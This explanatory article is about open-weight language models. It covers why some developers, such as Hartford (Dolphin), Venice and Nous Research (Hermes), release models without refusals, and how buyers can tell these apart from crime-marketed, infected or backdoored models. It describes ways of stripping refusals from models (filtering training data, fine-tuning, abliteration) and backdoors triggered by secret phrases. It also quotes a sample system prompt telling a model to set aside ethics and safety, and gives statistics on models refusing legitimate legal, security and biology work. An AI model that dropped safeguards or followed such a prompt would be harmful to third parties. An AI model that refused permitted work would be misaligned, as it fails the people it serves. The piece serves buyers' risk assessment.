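# Why some open source AI developers reject guardrails, and how buyers can tell safe models from malicious ones

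## What guardrails on an open model are, and four kinds of model that get called unsafe

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Its weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that store what it has learned. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to the models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Many people loosely call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline.

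Most chat models, open or not, decline some requests. A guardrail is any measure that stops a model from giving certain outputs. Some developers of open models object to guardrails and publish versions without them, citing freedom, ownership and performance. Other people sell models for crime, or rig a model to harm whoever runs it. All of these models can be labelled "unsafe" or "uncensored", and they often start from the same freely available models. A company that wants to use an open model therefore needs to tell them apart, which requires understanding how chat models come to refuse requests.

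### From base model to chat model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions like it, since a list of questions is also a plausible continuation. At this stage, developers have not trained it to decline any requests.

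Post-training makes the base model behave like an assistant. In instruction training, developers train the model on example requests with good answers, and they use reinforcement learning to reward the better answers it produces. Refusal training uses the same methods to teach the model to decline requests on the developer's forbidden list. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of open-weight models, gives one such list, which covers child sexual abuse material, instructions for causing real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment.

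Refusal training never separates harmful requests from legitimate ones perfectly. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 report by the radio network NPR, notes that some harmful requests get through while users complain that models refuse innocuous ones. Refusing a legitimate request is called a false refusal.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, so that the model lacks the knowledge instead of refusing to share it. OpenAI did this with hazardous biosecurity material for its gpt-oss models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, find the method promising for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, for which developers still depend on post-training.

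### Guardrails in the weights and guardrails around them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system may include a filter, which is separate software that checks each prompt or answer and blocks those it classes as harmful. The provider can also monitor accounts and close them.

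A download of the weights contains none of this. OpenAI was explicit about it when it released gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that enterprises will in some contexts need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into the company's hosted products. (A model card is the description that a publisher writes for its own model. OpenAI chose that term over "system card" because other people would be building the systems.)

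A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says easily disabled safeguards still protect against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and give downstream developers something to build into products. A firm running a model for its own staff has no reason to switch off its own filter. The ease of disabling a filter matters when the person running the model wants harmful answers.

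### What the owner of a copy can do

Refusal training remains in a downloaded model because it is stored in the same numbers, called weights, that hold the model's grammar and arithmetic. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. Their framework is a joint work of the research group Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases leading open-weight models, so the admission comes partly from a developer. But anyone who has the weights can change them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what another party may do with downloaded weights, from retraining them to removing safety mechanisms and redistributing the result, and adds, "None of this needs the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge."

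Three of these operations are routine, and most people who perform them have no quarrel with guardrails.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology reports, and a software firm might use its own code. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop refusing requests.

Compression, which engineers call quantization, means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. According to Google DeepMind, its largest Gemma 4 model, which has 31 billion parameters, takes up 64 gigabytes at the original 16 bits per weight and 19.2 gigabytes at roughly four. Developers often publish compressed versions of their models, and other people make more.

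Re-uploading means publishing the altered or repackaged copy under a new account. An account that does this with other people's models is a redistributor. Much of the downloading happens on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals publish models, each with its own page and model card. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from that site at over 3 million a month. Ollama is a free program that fetches open-weight models from a library of ready-packaged ones and runs them on the user's own computer. Outside developers make most of the models on both services, and a buyer may find an original listed next to a stranger's modified copy.

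To see how easily refusal training can be undone, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including base models, instruction-trained models and five variants that other researchers had specially hardened. It applied nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings of each. It scored the models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests, counting only cases in which a model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. All 21 scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. These are worst-case results for models far smaller than the leading ones, and the largest open models take expertise and expensive hardware to retrain. But that barrier protects less than it seems to, as Tse and colleagues observe, because one well-equipped team can remove a large model's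 guardrails and re-release it for everyone else.

Both groups of researchers also warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. A company that trains an open model on its own customer correspondence may end up with weaker guardrails without any warning. The original developer cannot repair the company's copy remotely. When users found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered them and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI put the previous version back on its servers. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI cannot roll back in the same way.

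### The claim that open models have no restrictions

In *Open source, open risks*, written for business readers on IBM's website, Owen-Jackson says that mainstream models have safety barriers while "open-source alternatives have no such restrictions". This common claim doesn't distinguish between models that have no guardrails and models whose guardrails an owner can remove.

For the main open-weight families, the first is false. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse and compared it with o4-mini, which it offered only as a hosted service. On OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests, a grading model judged 96.7 to 100 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's answers not unsafe, depending on the category, compared with 95.5 to 100 per cent for o4-mini. On a harder set, closer to real conversations, the ranges were 69 to 97 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and 66 to 93 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI ran these tests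 itself with its own graders, but it gave both models the same tests, and the open model did no worse. Google DeepMind tested every size of Gemma 4 with filters off and reports "minimal policy violations", without giving a rate. Hossain and colleagues say Meta's Llama family also has substantial safety training, but they list the details for the Mistral and Qwen families as unknown.

Government testers have found guardrails in Chinese open models as well, but with wide gaps. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers with no added filter, as a company hosting its own copy might. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked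 it to work step by step towards a functioning software exploit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the same failing in a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. An earlier evaluation by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

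In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, the American models ran with their providers' filters on, and the Chinese models ran without filters. The results fairly reflect what a customer gets in each case, but they don't isolate how well each developer trained its models to refuse.

Owen-Jackson's sentence is true of plain base models. He names EleutherAI, a research group that released one, GPT-J, in 2021. Developers still release base models, often alongside chat versions. *PACUTE* (2026), a study of how models handle Filipino, lists Google's "gemma-4-31B" on Hugging Face beside "gemma-4-31B-it", where "it" stands for instruction-tuned. The base version has had no refusal training because it has had no instruction training of any kind. Researchers and developers use such models as raw material. A base model is the wrong product to put in front of customers, but nobody has tampered with it.

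Owners can indeed remove an open model's guardrails. CAISI says its results show only how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts, since anyone hosting the model can remove its refusals. In January 2026, Vicens reported for Reuters (*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*) that researchers had found thousands of servers running open models outside the big platforms' controls, and hundreds of cases in which someone had removed the guardrails.

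### Four kinds of model, and whom each endangers

Once "has no guardrails" and "is dangerous to use" come apart, the models that attract the word "unsafe" sort into four kinds.

| Kind | What it is | Whom it chiefly endangers |
|---|---|---|
| Model with few or no refusals | A base model, or an "uncensored" model whose maker left out or removed the refusal training | Third parties, if a user wants to do harm |
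| Crime-marketed model | A model or chatbot that its seller advertises for fraud, malware or other crime, such as WormGPT | Third parties: the victims of the buyer |
| Infected model file | A download that carries malware, or hidden instructions aimed at whoever runs it | The person or company that runs it |
| Backdoored model | A model whose weights someone trained or edited to misbehave, often only when a secret trigger appears | The person or company that relies on it |

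Makers call these models "uncensored", a loaded word because it implies that every refusal is censorship, but it is the word buyers will see on the page. An uncensored model does what the user asks, so the harm depends on the user. NPR, citing the nonprofit Counter Extremism Project, reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research explosives. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, named catching bad actors and cybersecurity research as legitimate uses, and Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said that police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. An honest company that runs one internally faces no attack from the model itself, but it faces embarrassment, and possibly worse, if customers can reach the model. Hunter also told NPR that some models stripped of refusals not only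 answer but encourage the user, praising the idea of building a bomb.

A model marketed for crime may be technically identical to an uncensored one. The seller's stated purpose and the customers are different. A legitimate business is unlikely to encounter such a model unless someone uses it to help write a fraud aimed at that business.

With infected files and backdoored models, the buyer is the victim. Some model formats, and the scripts packaged with them, can run code on the computer that opens them, so an infected file can do damage before the model produces any output. A backdoored model can do harm without any malware. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs for months and insert a security hole only when a certain phrase appears in the request. Casper and colleagues explain that open models are exposed to this because a typical one passes through many stages of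 modification and redistribution, often across several countries, and any participant can tamper with it. A model's provenance is the record of those stages, including who made the model, what base model and data they used, and whether the file has changed since.

One download can belong to two of these kinds at once. An uncensored model may come in an infected file, and a backdoored model may still refuse every harmful request, as its original developer intended. The test most people think of first is to type in a forbidden question and see whether the model refuses, but this checks only the refusal training, not the loading script or a hidden trigger.

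## WizardLM-Uncensored and Dolphin: the argument from choice and ownership

Eric Hartford, a software engineer formerly at Microsoft, put some of the best-known uncensored models on Hugging Face in the spring of 2023. He had retrained WizardLM, an open chat model, to refuse far less, and he called the result WizardLM-Uncensored. So many people asked how he had done it that he wrote a blog post, *Uncensored Models*, published that May. He also used the post to defend making such models, and later developers still link to it.

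### How ChatGPT's refusals got into open models

Developers built WizardLM and its rivals on base models such as Meta's LLaMA. The instruction training required tens of thousands of example requests with answers, and developers typically got the answers by sending the requests to ChatGPT. Some of the answers were refusals, so a model trained on these examples learned when to refuse and how to word it, even if its own developers had never listed any forbidden subjects. Hartford compares this to a big brother teaching a little brother.

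His example from WizardLM's training data is a word puzzle framed as a spy story. The task is to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The answer in the data is a refusal to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". Training on such examples teaches a model to refuse harmless requests.

Hartford searched the data for refusals and answers he considered biased, and deleted as many as he could find. Then he trained the base model on the rest, following the original developers' method as closely as he could. His version was never trained on most of the examples that teach refusals, so he didn't have to remove them from a finished model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, calls this "de-aligned" training and contrasts it with "toxic" training, in which a developer adds harmful material to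 make a model better at producing it. Hugging Face hosts both kinds of model, and the study classes both as uncensored.

The programmer Simon Willison compared Hartford's dataset with the original to see what had been removed. In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, he reports that the original had 70,000 examples and Hartford's filtered version, confusingly named "unfiltered", had 54,974, a cut of more than a fifth. The filter removed any answer containing a phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry,", "respectful" and "morally". One harmless example it removed was a request to find the most frequent digit in a text. The user had forgotten to include the text, so the answer apologised and asked for it.

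### Four reasons to publish a model without refusals

Hartford uses "alignment" to mean the values and refusals that a developer trains into a model. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular, public-facing chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and adds that alignment protects the company behind the chatbot legally and politically. But he thinks models without alignment should also be available, and he gives four arguments for this.

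1. Cultures, religions and political parties disagree about values, and no one set is correct for everybody. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers all carry OpenAI's set. So every group should be able to have a model with its own.
2. Writing a novel with a torturer in it is lawful, and so are erotic roleplay and idle curiosity about how bombs work. Aligned models often refuse to help with such things. So people need models that will.
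3. A tool should do what its owner wants. A model running on my computer is my tool. So it should answer my question and not argue with me.
4. People who want customised values, which Hartford calls "composable alignment", have to build them on top of something. A model that already has someone else's values won't do. So somebody has to publish chat models with none.

### Whose values does a filtered model have?

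Refusals that serve a government or a company more than they protect anyone are easy to find. Mona Wang, who researches online censorship, and the engineer Kerem Göksel collected several. The Chinese model DeepSeek won't discuss Tiananmen Square. In the months before the 2024 American election, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about how to vote. In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel conclude that all alignment is censorship, which they define as any intentional suppression of content in an information system by states and corporations.

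On that definition, a refusal to explain bomb-making is also censorship. Wang and Göksel accept this, writing that censorship "isn't always inherently objectionable" and that where to draw the line is a political question. Calling a refusal censorship therefore doesn't show that it is wrong. Much of what they ask for is openness, with developers disclosing what they suppress and letting people appeal against it. They also want research into getting around the controls, which is closer to Hartford's project. But retraining a model to refuse less doesn't reveal what the original developer left out of the pre-training data.

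Wang and Göksel count the selective deletion of training data among the main methods of censorship, and Hartford used it to make WizardLM-Uncensored. He could say that deleting refusals undid someone else's choice, but deleting "biased" answers is harder to describe that way. A reader asked under his post how he would recognise a biased answer, and whether he wouldn't just be giving the model his own bias instead.

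The same dispute arose on Hugging Face. A user called mdegans alleged that the most popular filtering script, which the user attributed to Hartford, also deleted examples containing words such as "LGBT" and "feminism". The user argued that removing refusals didn't require this, and that it was wrong to call the result uncensored because the deletions were themselves censorship. A defender replied that the aim was to remove GPT-4's political bias and leave the model with the base model's bias, "which tends to be preferable". That is a value judgement that people who dislike the base model's bias will not share. According to mdegans, a team that Hartford had left removed only the refusals.

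A base model isn't a neutral starting point either. Hartford acknowledges this on the model card for *WizardLM 33B V1.0 Uncensored*, a later release from his group, Cognitive Computations. He writes that LLaMA "has inherent ethical beliefs" and that a truly uncensored model therefore doesn't exist. *MLLMEraser* (2025), a paper on making models forget things, found that the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, which is from another model family, could refuse sensitive requests although it had received no special safety training.

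OpenAI's influence also survived the filter. All 54,974 remaining answers came from GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and a list of phrases can't catch a slanted answer that avoids them. A small test suggests how unpredictable the results were. For 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, published later in 2023, a reporter asked two of Hartford's uncensored models a loaded question about race and intelligence. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored answered that there was "some evidence" for the claim in the question, while an early Dolphin model answered that science didn't support it. These are single answers from small models, but both models came from the same developer and had the same stated aim.

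Hartford published his filtered data and the script that produced it, so Willison could check them in an afternoon and critics could debate them. OpenAI has never disclosed ChatGPT's training in the same way. The argument from diverse values therefore supports having many models whose makers disclose their choices, but it gives much less support to treating a model without refusals as the neutral one.

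### Fiction, curiosity and the bomb question

Good evidence, including the spy puzzle, supports the complaint that guardrails block lawful uses. A chatbot that lectures a crime novelist wastes the novelist's time without preventing any harm.

This implies that refusals should be more accurate, but Hartford's conclusion is much broader. His method could not have produced a narrower result, because a filter that looks for "I'm sorry" deletes both the silly refusal of a word puzzle and the sensible refusal of a bomb recipe. His examples also differ in what they require, since a novel needs a convincing murderer but seldom a working method of murder.

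Questions asked out of curiosity are difficult to judge. Hartford argues that wanting to know how to build a bomb is completely different from building one, and that the knowledge is not illegal. The distinction is fair, but both kinds of people type the same question, and the text may not show which kind sent it. A developer who trains the model to refuse turns away a great many curious people to obstruct a few dangerous ones, while a developer who leaves refusals out makes the opposite trade-off. Comparing these choices would require knowing how many people of each kind are asking, which is hard to find out when models run on private computers. NPR notes that the developers of open-weight models can't see what users ask them.

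### "It's my computer, it should do what I want"

In his best-known passage, Hartford argues from ownership. He says his toaster toasts when he wants, his car drives where he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, and asks why a model on his own computer should decide whether to answer him.

Hartford soon published a rebuttal to his own post, most of it written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. He explained that he had asked GPT-4 because his human opponents tended to offer "shrill demagoguery" instead of civil argument. *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models* objects to the toaster comparison on the ground that AI can affect a whole society. It also points out that if every interest group deserves its own model, as Hartford argued, a hate group could claim one too, and that an obliging answer can still be wrong. On this view, filtering a dataset can't settle a question that is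 fundamentally ethical.

Hartford then had GPT-4 write a counter-rebuttal for his side. The argument was that police should deal with extremists, and that misuse should be handled through education and punishment, just as society lets people drive, although cars can kill, and holds drivers to account when they break the rules. In a short verdict of his own, Hartford wrote that both sides had some validity, but that his argument was "stronger and, of course, correct".

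The car is an awkward example for his argument, because governments license drivers, register vehicles and require manufacturers to fit brakes and seat belts, whatever the owner would prefer. Treating models like cars would mean having both rules for users and built-in safety equipment.

The knife is a closer comparison, since almost anyone can buy one. But unlike a knife, a model can supply expertise that its user lacks, and it can do the work over and over. The psychologist Gary Marcus made the point about repetition in a July 2023 New York Times report, which the First Amendment Coalition summarised. He said someone could retrain an uncensored chatbot to tell a particular story and have it produce endless variations that sound like real people. Some models stripped of refusals have also given approving replies to users' plans to build a bomb.

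An uncensored model is more like a search engine, a comparison suggested to NPR by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program for removing refusals. Hartford made a similar point when he told 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model". A refusal gives very little protection when the user can find the same answer with one web search. The comparison is weaker when the user wants something a search engine doesn't provide, such as a scam letter written for a particular victim or help with the step where an attack keeps failing.

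Even if the analogy were perfect, it would leave out the people harmed by how a model is used. Ownership settles disputes between a buyer and a maker. If a manufacturer blocks other companies' ink from its printers, a printer's owner has a reasonable complaint. A fraud victim is neither buyer nor maker, and it makes no difference to the victim that the fraudster owned his computer.

Hartford writes on his model cards that users are responsible for whatever they do with the model, as they would be with a gun or a lighter, and that "publishing anything this model generates is the same as publishing it yourself". His position is therefore that the user should answer for harm after it happens. That works tolerably well against people the police can find, but badly against the operators of the criminal chatbot services described in *Malla* (2024), some of which ran on hobbyists' uncensored models.

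The ownership argument also supports less than Hartford needs it to. It supports a person's right to alter a copy of a model, which an open-weight release already allows in practice. It doesn't justify the separate act of publishing the altered copy for everyone else, or show that the original developer was wrong to include refusals, since the owner is free to remove them. For a company, "my computer" is also ambiguous, because the firm owns the machine but employees or customers type the questions. A firm may have good reason to want a model that follows the firm's instructions and refuses some requests from its users.

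### Whether customised values need an empty model

Hartford's last argument is about engineering, and practice has partly overtaken it.

A company can add its own rules to a model with a system prompt, fine-tuning, or a filter around the model. A system prompt, the cheapest of these, is a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. All three methods work on a model that already refuses some requests, so a Catholic charity that wants a stricter chatbot than OpenAI's or Google's loses nothing by starting with such a model.

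A publisher of violent thrillers, by contrast, wants the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and a system prompt may not override that training. Hartford's premise is true for customers who need looser rules but mostly false for those who need tighter ones.

Yet even the looser kind of model doesn't have to start from one without refusals, because developers can change a finished model's values by training it further. The makers of Dolphin, the family of models that Hartford began after WizardLM-Uncensored, now often start from other companies' finished chat models. For one edition they used the instruction-trained version of a Mistral model, according to OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), a listing on a marketplace that sells access to many models. For another they took a small model from the American company Arcee AI and, in their own words, decensored it directly. In their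 own test, the original answered 77 per cent of the requests and their version answered all of them.

An uncensored model can still save a customer that work. In 2023, Hartford planned to release a model without alignment and have others add "alignment (of any sort)" as a separate layer. The important question for a business is whether anyone adds that layer.

### Dolphin and the claim that the deployer should set the rules

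Dolphin began in 2023 as an open imitation of Orca, a Microsoft model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing through a grant. Hartford told 404 Media that the firm had no control over the project beyond deciding whether he thanked it publicly. That December he released a version built on Mixtral, about a week after the French company Mistral published that model, according to DailyAI's *Dolphin Mixtral* (2023). On the model card for another early release, *dolphin 2 6 phi 2*, he warned that the model would comply with any request, "even unethical ones".

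By then he had refined the ownership argument into one companies could use. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media. He wanted service providers to control it, so that Catholic community services could have their AI and Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, could have theirs. In this version of the argument, alignment is decided by the deployer, meaning whoever offers the model to users in a product.

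This argument has merit. A deployer knows its customers and the laws it works under, and it will face the lawsuits or bad press if something goes wrong. A developer writing one set of refusals for the whole world has to guess at those customers and laws. The argument also fits Hartford's concession about public chatbots, since the company running the chatbot would add the restrictions.

Hartford's group is now called Quixi AI and lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its values. Dolphin has moved to a separate account, dphn, where its makers address businesses directly. On the card for *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano*, which they adapted from an Arcee AI model, they write that with Dolphin, "You decide the alignment." They complain that the providers of services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini control the system prompt, change or retire versions that a customer's software depends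 on, impose one set of values on every application, and can see the customer's queries.

Only the complaint about values is about refusals. The other three are about renting a model from someone else, and a company can resolve them by running any open-weight model on its own machines, including gpt-oss or Gemma with their refusal training intact. Privacy and stable versions are therefore reasons to choose an open model, but not specifically an uncensored one.

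Those who choose Dolphin have to set the rules that the developer would otherwise have set. The makers tell them to do this through the system prompt, and warn that without one the model "will act in a default way that might not be what you want". A business would then need to know how reliably the model follows its rules. A bank, for example, might tell its assistant not to discuss ways of hiding money, and would need to know whether the assistant still refuses when a customer insists. The model card reports how many requests the model answers, and counts a high score as success, but it doesn't report how often the model obeys a deployer's prohibitions.

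Training that rewards a model for answering everything could plausibly make it worse at refusing when a deployer wants it to. When the 404 Media reporter asked an early Dolphin dangerous questions in 2023, it warned him or objected at first, then answered when he pressed it. That result is only suggestive, because the model was older and the article mentions no deployer's rules for it to follow. A company can test for this problem with a few dozen awkward questions before launch, and should also put a filter around the model so that it doesn't depend on the system prompt alone.

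The deployer principle also has a gap when people run a model privately. Someone who downloads Dolphin to a laptop and uses it alone is both the deployer and the user, so there is no service provider to impose the restrictions that Hartford assigns to that role.

### The Venice edition

Venice.ai is a deployer that took up the offer and wanted hardly any rules. The company, founded by Erik Voorhees, sells access to AI models and promises privacy and few restrictions. In 2025 it worked with Dolphin's makers on a special edition of a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The makers call this a "collaborative project". Their model card, reproduced in *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?* by the hosting company FriendliAI, gives the goal as the "most uncensored version" of that model. The special edition became the default for all Venice users under the name Venice Uncensored.

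A later version for roleplay replaced it as the default. Its model card, dphn's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, repeats word for word the pitch about the deployer deciding the guidelines, followed by a sample system prompt that tells the model to set aside ethics, legality and safety. Venice Uncensored 1.2, again made with Dolphin, came out in 2026 and can also process images, according to *Venice Just Trained Its Flagship Uncensored Model on Bittensor*, an article in the cryptocurrency trade publication TAO Daily.

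Venice advertises its lack of rules as the product. When it launched its phone app in August 2025, it promised "honest answers to any question" and the freedom to "create without restrictions", in a post quoted by Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication. Venice is a popular, easily accessed service, the kind for which Hartford had called alignment unarguably good. But his principle that the deployer should choose gives Venice no reason to choose differently. To say that Venice has chosen badly, Hartford would need a standard for judging deployers, which his arguments don't supply.

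Other businesses can build on the Venice model too. OpenRouter's announcement, *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop*, put the model's refusal rate at 2.2 per cent, against 71 per cent for Claude and 64 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Those are sales figures, and they depend entirely on which questions the testers asked. A set made up mostly of forbidden requests would produce numbers like these, and they don't show how often Claude refuses ordinary office work. The announcement also promises "no server-side storage or filtering". A company that uses this model for customer service therefore gets very little refusal training and no filter from the provider, and has to add its own safeguards before customers use it.

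## Hermes 4: whether guardrails make a model perform worse

Some developers give a more practical reason for leaving refusals out. They say guardrails make a model worse at its job, which, if true, would matter even to a company with no objection to refusals in principle. Nous Research, which trains the open-weight Hermes models, treats willingness to answer as part of a model's quality. When it launched Hermes 4 in August 2025, it called the models "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". It published their refusal scores in the same table as their scores for mathematics, coding and reading comprehension.

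### What Nous means by "neutrally aligned"

*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes three models, with 405 billion, 70 billion and 14 billion parameters. Nous built the two larger models on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest on Alibaba's Qwen3, and trained all three on about five million examples. Users can switch on a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its working at length before it answers.

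A "neutrally aligned" model, in Nous's sense, has few built-in refusals and disclaimers and takes its character from the instructions that a user or deployer supplies. Hartford had taken much the same approach with Dolphin. Teknium and colleagues complain that other companies' models show "policy rigidity", a tendency to put policy first even when a prompt is plainly fiction. In their trials, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 often added disclaimers about being an AI or changed their responses to fit safety rules. Hermes 4 tended to treat a fictional prompt as role-play and stay in character.

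Nous does want some refusals, though, and its own test shows which.

### How RefusalBench works

Nous's staff listed 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse, and wrote 166 prompts by hand to cover them. They used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to judge whether each tested model's reply was a refusal. A model earns credit for answering in 29 of the categories and for refusing in the other three, which cover harm to children, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The published score is an average over five runs.

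| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4.3 36B | 72.3 with reasoning, 74.6 without |
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 with reasoning, 39.9 without |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 with reasoning, 49.0 without |
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 with reasoning, 43.2 without |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
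| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |

The top row comes from the model card for *Hermes 4.3 36B*, a later model that Nous Research built on a base model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It is the newest general-purpose Hermes model on the list of releases in Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* claims the best RefusalBench result "across all popular closed and open models". The model card's claim is narrower because it excludes "abliterated" models, which have had their refusals removed after training. The card also gives Nous's previous best as 59.5, from Hermes 4 70B. But the technical report had already listed a score of 74.3 for the smaller 14B model, so the new record is only 0.3 points higher.

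The scores do show that Hermes models refuse much less than most of their rivals. But a "neutrally aligned" model can still refuse many requests, and turning reasoning on or off can by itself change a model's score by 14 points or more.

These scores are much weaker evidence of usefulness. Like OpenRouter's figures for the Venice model, they depend on the choice of questions, and Nous chose requests that leading models tend to refuse. Outside the three exceptions, every answer earns credit, whether or not the request was legitimate or the answer was right. Nous wants requests covered by the exceptions to be refused, but the total score doesn't show how often Hermes refuses them. The table also compares Hermes only with models from 2025 or earlier.

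The argument that guardrails hurt performance needs more than a measure of willingness, because it usually runs together three separate claims:

- Guarded models refuse legitimate work.
- Refusal training lowers a model's ability on other tasks.
- Removing the refusals restores that ability.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, but Fable has stricter filters around it for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. A biologist may find that Fable refuses work that Mythos would do, but the filters cannot have damaged the model's ability because they do not change the weights.

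### How often guarded models refuse legitimate work

Researchers measure false refusals with prompts that look dangerous but aren't. A typical one might ask how to kill a process on a computer. The first test devoted to the problem, XSTest, has 250 such prompts, all written by hand. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts, which a program generated by rewriting others. According to Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, the OR-Bench researchers compared 32 models and found that the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests. (Weidener and colleagues' own test shares its name with Nous's but has nothing to do with it.)

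Leading models have nearly solved the older test, XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several prompt collections in August 2026. Their refusal rates ranged from 0.4 to 2.8 per cent on XSTest, from 6.2 to 32.8 per cent on the more difficult OR-Bench-Hard, and from 15.2 to 45.2 per cent on the newer FalseReject.

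Those higher figures come from prompts that are all borderline by design, and few businesses send many like them. The figures therefore do not measure how much ordinary work a model refuses. They are most useful for comparing models and as a warning to companies whose ordinary work involves violence, crime, disease or hacking.

Courts are in that position. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) tested four small open-weight models of the kind a law office might run on its own machine to keep case files private. The study asked the models to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of facts in criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. In English, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8 per cent of the paragraphs. It refused 69.0 per cent when the prompt began by saying the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court, the sort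 of context that prompting guides recommend.

The office could solve this problem without an uncensored model by switching to another guarded one, though it would have to test in its own languages. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, in similar sizes, refused no more than 0.5 per cent of the same paragraphs in any language, with or without the statement about the court. Apertus, a Swiss model, refused few paragraphs except in French, where the statement raised its refusal rate from 1.1 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers ran all four models locally with no provider's filter, so the refusals came from the weights.

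Models also refuse legitimate requests from security staff. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports refusal rates of 43.8 per cent for help with hardening a system against attack, 34.3 per cent for malware analysis and 22.7 per cent for vulnerability assessment. Models refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. As in the Swiss study, they refused more often when users explained that they had authorisation. Hugging Face's own security team ran into refusals while dealing with a breach in July 2026.

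Models differ even more in biology. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The task stayed the same within each set, but the target changed from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism, then to one on an official list of the most serious threats. They sent all 141 prompts to 19 models in May 2026, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

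A good guardrail refuses dangerous requests and lets harmless ones through, so Weidener and colleagues also scored each model with a statistic called Youden's J, the share of risky prompts the model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh in how much it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at catching risky prompts. Nous's test doesn't separate refusals of risky prompts from refusals of harmless ones, because it rewards answering outside its three exceptions.

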